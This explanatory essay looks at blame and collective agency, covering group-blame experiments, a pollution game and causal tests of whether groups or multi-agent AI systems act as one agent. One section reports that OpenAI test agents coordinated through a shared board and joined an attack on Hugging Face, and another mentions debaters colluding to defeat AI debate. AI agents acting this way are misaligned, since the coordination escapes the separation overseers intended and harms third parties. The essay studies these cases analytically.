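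Tanibe and colleagues looked for the cause by varying how close-knit a group was. They asked 117 Japanese students to read about a university club and a food company. In one version, members worked together and met often, while in the other they mostly worked separately. Students thought the close-knit groups were more capable of planning and feeling, but that their members were less capable of planning and just as capable of feeling. The experiment measured beliefs about minds, not blame, so it supports only part of the argument.

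A study of companies that had behaved unethically suggests the opposite. The public became less keen to punish a company when it blamed an employee, according to a description of the study by the Public Affairs Council, an American association for people who manage companies' relations with government and the public. Companies may therefore find it easier to pick a scapegoat than to fix the problem, according to the study.

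In other cases, blaming an organisation seems to increase the blame on the person at the top. Columbia Business School's *Blame Game* describes a Japanese air crash that killed 520 people, after which the airline's president resigned and travelled the country apologising to the victims' families. Michael Morris, who also led the research on market metaphors, had found that East Asians were less likely than Americans to see a single individual as the cause of an event. Morris and two colleagues suggested that people may blame the organisation first and then extend that blame to the leader who represents it. Toronto Metropolitan University's *People judge companies more favorably when higher-ups take blame for ethical scandals* describes research that also found people hold senior managers more responsible for scandals than ordinary employees. Describing a company as guilty may therefore protect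 a clerk but not the chief executive.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a writer personifies a company. To find out, researchers could give people two reports of the same scandal, one with the wording "the bank wanted higher fees" and the other with "the bank's directors wanted higher fees", and then ask how much blame each director deserves. *The paradox of group mind* comes closer than most to testing this, because it suggests that "people in a group" may seem to have more mind than "a group of people", but it calls the evidence preliminary. There is even less evidence for markets and races, which don't have members the way a club does.

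### "The system did it"

Without good experiments, the case for and against blaming a system rests mostly on argument. The best reason to blame the system is that people often look for a villain who doesn't exist, or whose removal would change nothing. If Steve sold his farm on Alexander's polluted lake, the new owner would still gain $299 by leaving the filter off. A campaign against Steve's greed would use up effort that could have gone into pushing for a fine on farms without filters.

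Looking for a culprit can also make it harder to learn what happened, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes. The Economist points out that America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent a repeat, and explicitly doesn't assign blame. Compensation doesn't always require blame either. Sweden pays patients for avoidable harm even if no one was at fault, whereas patients in Britain have to go to court and prove negligence.

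But somebody may have made the rules or kept them in place. Suppose the local council plans a fine large enough to keep every filter running, and an investor who hopes to buy bankrupt farms cheaply bribes the councillors to drop the plan. The system still explains why each farmer pollutes, but the bribe explains why there is no fine, and neither the investor nor the councillors were caught in the farmers' trap. A company that calls the AI race unstoppable while lobbying over its rules has a similarly weak case for blaming the system.

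The farmers share some of the blame. Steve saves money at his neighbours' expense. He can't clean the lake alone, but he can vote for the fine, report the bribe and keep his filter on once the others do. "The system did it" is a fair defence for not making a useless sacrifice, but a poor one for opposing a rule that would have made the sacrifice unnecessary.

### An oath that nobody swore

In 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI meant to work separately during tests began cooperating through a shared message board and took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) asks how people make sense of such an event. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for anyone to read, so people have to tell a much shorter story. Stories usually have a main character, and within days journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive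 mind".

Grinbaum compares these accounts with the Book of the Watchers, an ancient Jewish text in which angels decide to come down to Earth and marry human women. Their leader, Shemihazah, worries that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so all two hundred swear an oath on Mount Hermon to go through with it. Grinbaum calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a gradual process as if it had begun with a scene like this.

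The first message on the AI agents' main board was a request for help. Their shared rules developed later, without any such oath, as agents copied and answered one another. Grinbaum points out that Rousseau's social contract also presents a society as the product of a single agreement, although Rousseau's argument doesn't depend on anyone having signed one.

Grinbaum also expects observers to look for a Shemihazah, or leader. Coordinators came and went during the attack, and others took over their work. Investigators found that even the obvious candidate, an agent that handed out many tasks, wasn't the main coordinator. Anyone who mistook this agent for the leader would blame the wrong culprit and wrongly expect shutting it down to end the attack.

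Most of the news reports that Grinbaum quotes cast the collective as the main character, but few of the quoted phrases single out a leader. The reports are therefore weaker evidence for the claim that readers look for a leader than for the rest of the argument. Grinbaum has no experiment showing that readers do this, although the research on blaming chief executives makes it plausible.

Grinbaum thinks the collective is more than a way of describing its members. Some agents treated its rules and interests as reasons to act, even when doing so hurt their own tasks. By contrast, none of the farmers on the lake polluted for the lake's sake. But he denies that this makes the collective a responsible person, because its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody had a way to hold it to account. A company's board usually does have a list of members, a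 voting rule and a court that can summon it.

Grinbaum worries mainly that blaming the collective will reduce scrutiny of the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. Waytz and Young's results support this only indirectly, because they concern a group's own members, and OpenAI's staff were not members of the agents' collective. Personifying the agents also does not always hide their maker. A headline Grinbaum cites from the technology site The Decoder refers to "OpenAI's rogue AI collective", which blames the collective but also names the company.

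Grinbaum argues that developers must account for their choices even when agents act together in ways that no designer intended. He adds that anyone who proposes another experiment of this kind must explain to the people it could affect what would now justify running it. People chose to run the tests, so they would owe that explanation whether or not the agents as a group had a goal of their own.

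## Which of these systems pass a test for agency

Investigators of OpenAI's runaway agents were left with the question of whether the group acted as one agent, which blame alone doesn't settle. The answer also matters for safety, because a developer who checked each agent separately could miss a goal that only the group pursues. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists large collectives of AI agents among four routes by which AI could come to surpass whole organisations of people.

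In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for describing a system as an agent. Like Dennett, they judge the description by how well it predicts the system's behaviour, but they also require its predictions to stay correct after somebody changes the system or its surroundings.

### A simpler model that still predicts

The test compares two models of the group. The detailed model includes every member's aims and the ways their choices affect one another. In the simpler model, one imaginary agent makes all the choices in pursuit of a single aim. We change something in the detailed model, such as a price, and make the matching change in the simpler one. If the two models give matching results after every such change, the group counts as one agent.

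Alexander's polluted lake can serve as a test case. Suppose the imaginary agent decides for all thousand fish farms and wants the water to be as dirty as possible. When filters cost $300 a month, it will switch them all off, as the real farmers do. But it will also leave them off when they cost 50 cents a month, a price at which the real farmers would install them. An agent that wanted the highest total profit would keep all the filters running at $300 a month, which the real farmers would not do.

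Now suppose the agent wants to maximise

(number of missing filters) × (filter cost − $1 − any fine)

which is the lake's potential function with room for a fine. This agent removes every filter at $300 and keeps them all if filters cost 50 cents or the fine is $300, just as the farmers do. The lake therefore passes, although no farmer cares about this quantity. (Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss the lake, so this is an application of their test and not one of their results.)

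Passing the test doesn't prove that anyone holds the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, and don't claim that agency consists only of rational, goal-driven behaviour.

In symbols, *V* stands for the variables in the detailed model and *V*\* for those in the simpler one. A function τ translates outcomes, for example by turning a thousand separate filter decisions into one joint decision. Another function, ω, translates changes. The simpler model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if

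P[τ(*V*); *y*] = P\*[*V*\*; ω(*y*)]

for every change *y* that ω can translate. P gives the probability of each outcome once everyone has settled on a strategy that suits them, given what the others are doing. If the detailed model can settle in several ways, the simpler one must be able to settle in the same ways.

The imaginary agent must also be rational. In the usual version of the test, this means that in every situation *c* it chooses a strategy *s* that makes

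E[*U*; *s*, *c*]

as large as possible, where *U* is its utility function and E means the expected value.

### An actor and a critic

Many AI systems that learn by trial and error have two parts. The *actor* chooses what to do, and the *critic* predicts how much reward each choice will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, because the actor aims for a high prediction from the critic and the critic aims for an accurate one.

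Suppose a delivery robot can take a canal path or a main road. Its parcel has a 20% chance of arriving on time by the canal and a 70% chance by the road. The customer gives a reward for 90% of punctual parcels and 10% of late ones. An accurate critic will predict an average reward of

canal: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

road: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

so the actor takes the road. If an eccentric new customer rewards 90% of late parcels and 10% of punctual ones, the predictions become 0.74 for the canal and 0.34 for the road, and the actor switches to the canal. A single agent that simply maximised reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this holds for any such probabilities when the system makes one decision at a time, so the actor and critic together count as an agent whose goal is reward.

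This solved a puzzle about what such a system has an incentive to influence. The standard method, applied to each part separately, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to affect when the parcel arrives, but the robot as a whole obviously does. Kenton and colleagues had suggested treating the two parts as a single agent in 2023, but had not shown why this was legitimate.

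However, the simpler model contains no critic, so it can't be used to work out what would happen if an engineer froze the critic's predictions. With the predictions frozen, the actor would keep taking the road even for the eccentric customer, and the system would stop maximising reward.

### Why a stone can count as an agent

If a utility function gives every possible outcome the same score, any behaviour is rational, because nothing else would have scored higher. A stone maximises this function whether it stays where it is or rolls downhill. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing the stone this way never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no predictions. Describing Dennett's lectern as "wanting" to stay where it is has much the same defect.

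They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its strategy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the stone but still includes odd cases, such as a shop that always copies the pricing policy of the shop opposite. Its policy changes whenever its neighbour's does, and a constant utility function makes every change rational. To say anything useful about the shop, we need a utility function that rules out some of the things it might do.

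Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that, roughly, a group can't change strategy if none of its members ever does. More precisely, the group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's strategy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's joint action depends, and that every change one could make to the simpler model matches some change in the detailed model.

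For example, if every fish farmer had signed an unbreakable contract to run a filter at any price, the lake would no longer count as a non-trivial agent. The result doesn't exclude the market in which Pilgrim and colleagues had AI agents do sums, because bankruptcies changed the mix of prompts depending on how the market paid, even though each agent kept the same prompt. If the researchers had never removed any agents, the population's strategy would have been as fixed as each agent's.

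The limit could be useful in AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The method may fail if the debaters secretly work together, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would be reassuring. But the condition is strict, because many AI systems adjust their strategies to one another as they train. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first example and say the field needs a fuller theory.

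### Two friends who want the same thing

People who share a goal do not necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose two friends have lost each other in town and have no phones. Each can go to the park or the café. Both rate meeting in the park at 2, meeting in the café at 1 and missing each other at 0.

The friends fail the test even though they want exactly the same thing. If each expects the other to go to the café, neither can gain by going to the park alone, so they may well end up in the café. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the park. The friends would pass if each chose a place on the assumption that the other would respond by going there too, because both would then go to the park.

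A system can pass the test without a shared goal, as the fish farmers do even though each cares only about his own profit. Sharing a goal is also not enough to pass, since the friends agree about everything and still fail.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead tests whether a group's members benefit. It combines their beliefs into one set of probabilities and checks whether any member's expected welfare is lower under the combined beliefs than under the member's own. A group passes if no member's is. The causal test doesn't measure whether members benefit, so a lake full of ruined fish farms can pass it.

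### Countries that vote on pollution

Many groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately. To measure how good the fit is, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility function

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is their own country's pollution and *Q* is the world's. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. A tax or a campaign can make pollution less attractive to some citizens by lowering their *a*. The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

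How well this works depends on the voting rule. Suppose three citizens' ideal pollution levels are 2, 3 and 10. Under median voting, the middle choice wins, so the country pollutes at level 3. Under the random dictator rule, a citizen drawn by lot decides, so the level could be 2, 3 or 10. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report how much they value each level, and payments remove any reason to lie. The country then chooses the level with the highest total value, which is 5 if all three feel equally strongly.

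Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to work out how changes to citizens' preferences would alter the countries' utility functions, using 1,000 sets of changes. They then tested its predictions on 500 new sets. For comparison, they calculated the error of a baseline that always predicts no change in pollution.

| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
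|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

VCG was bound to do well because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function. The single-agent model is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The median voting result is more interesting because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent when the middle voter decides.

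Under the random dictator rule, whoever wins the draw is a perfectly consistent goal-holder, and someone who knew which citizen it was could predict the country's choice exactly. The rule scores poorly because the next draw will probably pick someone with different preferences, not because these countries behave irrationally. Even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large under this rule as under the others.

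The voting example also shows a weakness in the test. Jørgensen and colleagues put few general restrictions on ω, the function that translates changes from one model to the other, so someone determined to see an agent could explain every surprise as a change in the agent's tastes. Checking the predictions on new taxes guards against this, because the translation has to work for cases that were not used to build it.

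### Ten agents and a hidden number

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest testing groups of language models but haven't done so. The closest measurement is in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), which looked for information that a group's members carry together but not separately.

In Riedl's game, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total was 20 too low and every agent added 5, the next total would be 30 too high. To succeed, the agents had to respond differently from one another.

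Information that several sources carry only in combination is called *synergy*. If two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells us whether the results match, but the two together do. One of Riedl's measures of synergy was

I(*V* now; *V* next) − [I(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + I(*X*₁₀ now; *V* next)]

where *V* is the difference between the group's total and the target, *X*₁ to *X*₁₀ are the agents' guesses, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive result means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of all ten guesses would suggest.

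Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a *persona*, with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, each agent received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The corrected measure of synergy was above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual games gave a statistically significant result, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy depends on pooling many games. The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of any three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error. After correction, this measure was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third.

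However, the better-coordinated groups weren't significantly more likely to find the number. Synergy predicted success only in combination with *redundancy*, meaning information that several agents share. Riedl interprets this to mean that a successful group needs members who play different roles but work toward the same goal. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

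*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes that matter for the task. This rule is sensible for claims about emergence, but it doesn't test for agency. The two coins carry synergy about whether they match, but they aren't trying to do anything. The lake passes the causal test with no synergy, because its identical farms all do the same thing and we can learn about all the filters by looking at one. Riedl also warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can produce it.

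Researchers could easily run a causal test of the guessing groups by changing the target mid-game and checking whether the ten agents respond as a single agent would if it were trying to reduce the error.

### Six systems compared

The causal test considers only a fixed list of possible moves. The imaginary agent on the lake can only switch filters on or off, so it will comply if the fine is large enough. William James's Romeo, faced with a wall, looks for moves that nobody had listed. So it helps to combine the causal test with James's question about what happens when something gets in the way.

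The table covers the main cases. A dagger (†) marks entries that come from applying the two tests to a case and that nobody has published as results. The other entries summarise published findings and arguments.

| System | What rises | Who could hold the goal | What happens at an obstacle | What agent language predicts correctly | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moloch (the lake) | The potential function† | Nobody. Each farmer wants his own profit | A fine stops the pollution. Individual farmers may cheat† | Filters disappear although everyone loses† | Moloch should want dirty water at any price† |
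| The market | In ideal conditions, total satisfaction weighted by wealth | Nobody | Traders look for ways round it, each for their own reasons† | Where output settles in some simple markets† | Millions of buyers should act like one shopper |
| The firm | Profit, imperfectly | The board and managers, or a program in charge | The firm can plan a way round, even in advance† | General price levels | The firm should take every available profit |
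| The AI race | In simple models, the risk of disaster | Nobody. Developers and governments have their own aims | It continues if one developer stops, but may end if all slow down† | Rivals cut safety when they fear losing | Rushing should be inevitable† |
| The Production Web | Output, in Critch's stories | The programs running the companies, but not the web† | Other companies replace any that drop out | Automation spreads, whoever starts it | The web should have a plan to remove people† |
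| The simulated market of language models | The agents' average earnings† | Nobody. The agents didn't know the payment rule | It adapts afterwards, as germs do† | Short answers where tokens cost money, careful ones where errors do† | The agents should want to survive† |

Some markets pass the causal test and others fail. If a tax adds £3 to the cost of every crate, the two water companies will each cut their output from 4 crates to 3. A single agent maximising their potential function would make the same cuts, with the 12 in the formula reduced to 9 to account for the tax. Priya and Tom, taken together, fail the test when the café swaps its prices, because no single shopper with fixed tastes would have bought what they bought in both weeks.

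Wentworth suggested describing markets that fail the test as a committee in which every member has a veto. *Why Subagents?*, the essay that sets out his original view of markets, argues that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences among a limited number of options, even preferences that depend on history. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. A market's history affects its preferences through the distribution of wealth.

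The AI race can fail the test in the same way as the two friends. In Carlsmith's example, the two countries may both hold back or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do, while a single agent would choose one and stick to it. If the countries were hostile enough to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be the only stable outcome. We could then predict their behaviour well by treating them as a single agent that wanted to rush, so describing the race as having its own momentum becomes more accurate as hostility grows.

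The firm has the best claim to be a goal-holder, although its goal isn't simply profit. When supermarkets changed owners, their prices changed too, even though their customers stayed much the same. An observer who treated each chain as a single agent with its own pricing policy would have predicted this, but a perfect profit maximiser would have had little reason to change the prices.

Outsiders can also check a firm's budgets and minutes to see whether it represented an aim before acting on it. Researchers have begun to look for similar evidence inside AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a language-model agent had to reach a goal while researchers altered its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant things that looked like goals could affect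 its behaviour. The researchers could also recover a rough map of where the agent and its goal were, and several steps of its plan, from the model's internal activity. In the lake example, they would find nothing comparable except in the heads of individual farmers.

Pilgrim and colleagues set different payment rules and observed how whole populations responded, which is close to what the causal test requires. With fines, the average agent went from losing about 215 units a round to earning 70. With a charge per token, the average loss shrank. Both changes are in the direction we would expect from an imaginary agent that wanted higher earnings, but two payment rules are too few to show that the populations would always behave like one.

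Pilgrim and colleagues describe this as a collective optimisation process that operates above the individual agent, but the process has no foresight. If they had announced that fines would replace the token charge in round 13, a planner would have started checking its sums by then, but the population would have kept giving short, wrong answers until the fines bankrupted enough of the agents.

No one can run either test on the Production Web, because it exists only in Critch's stories. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that "agent-agnostic" describes processes that we understand better through roles, such as producer and consumer, than through particular agents. Researchers could build a small version by giving language models the roles of mines, factories and banks, then swap the models between roles to see whether production keeps rising. If it did, the process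 would be robust in Critch's sense. It would count as a single agent only if one utility function also predicted what all the companies together would do after a new tax or a shortage of steel.
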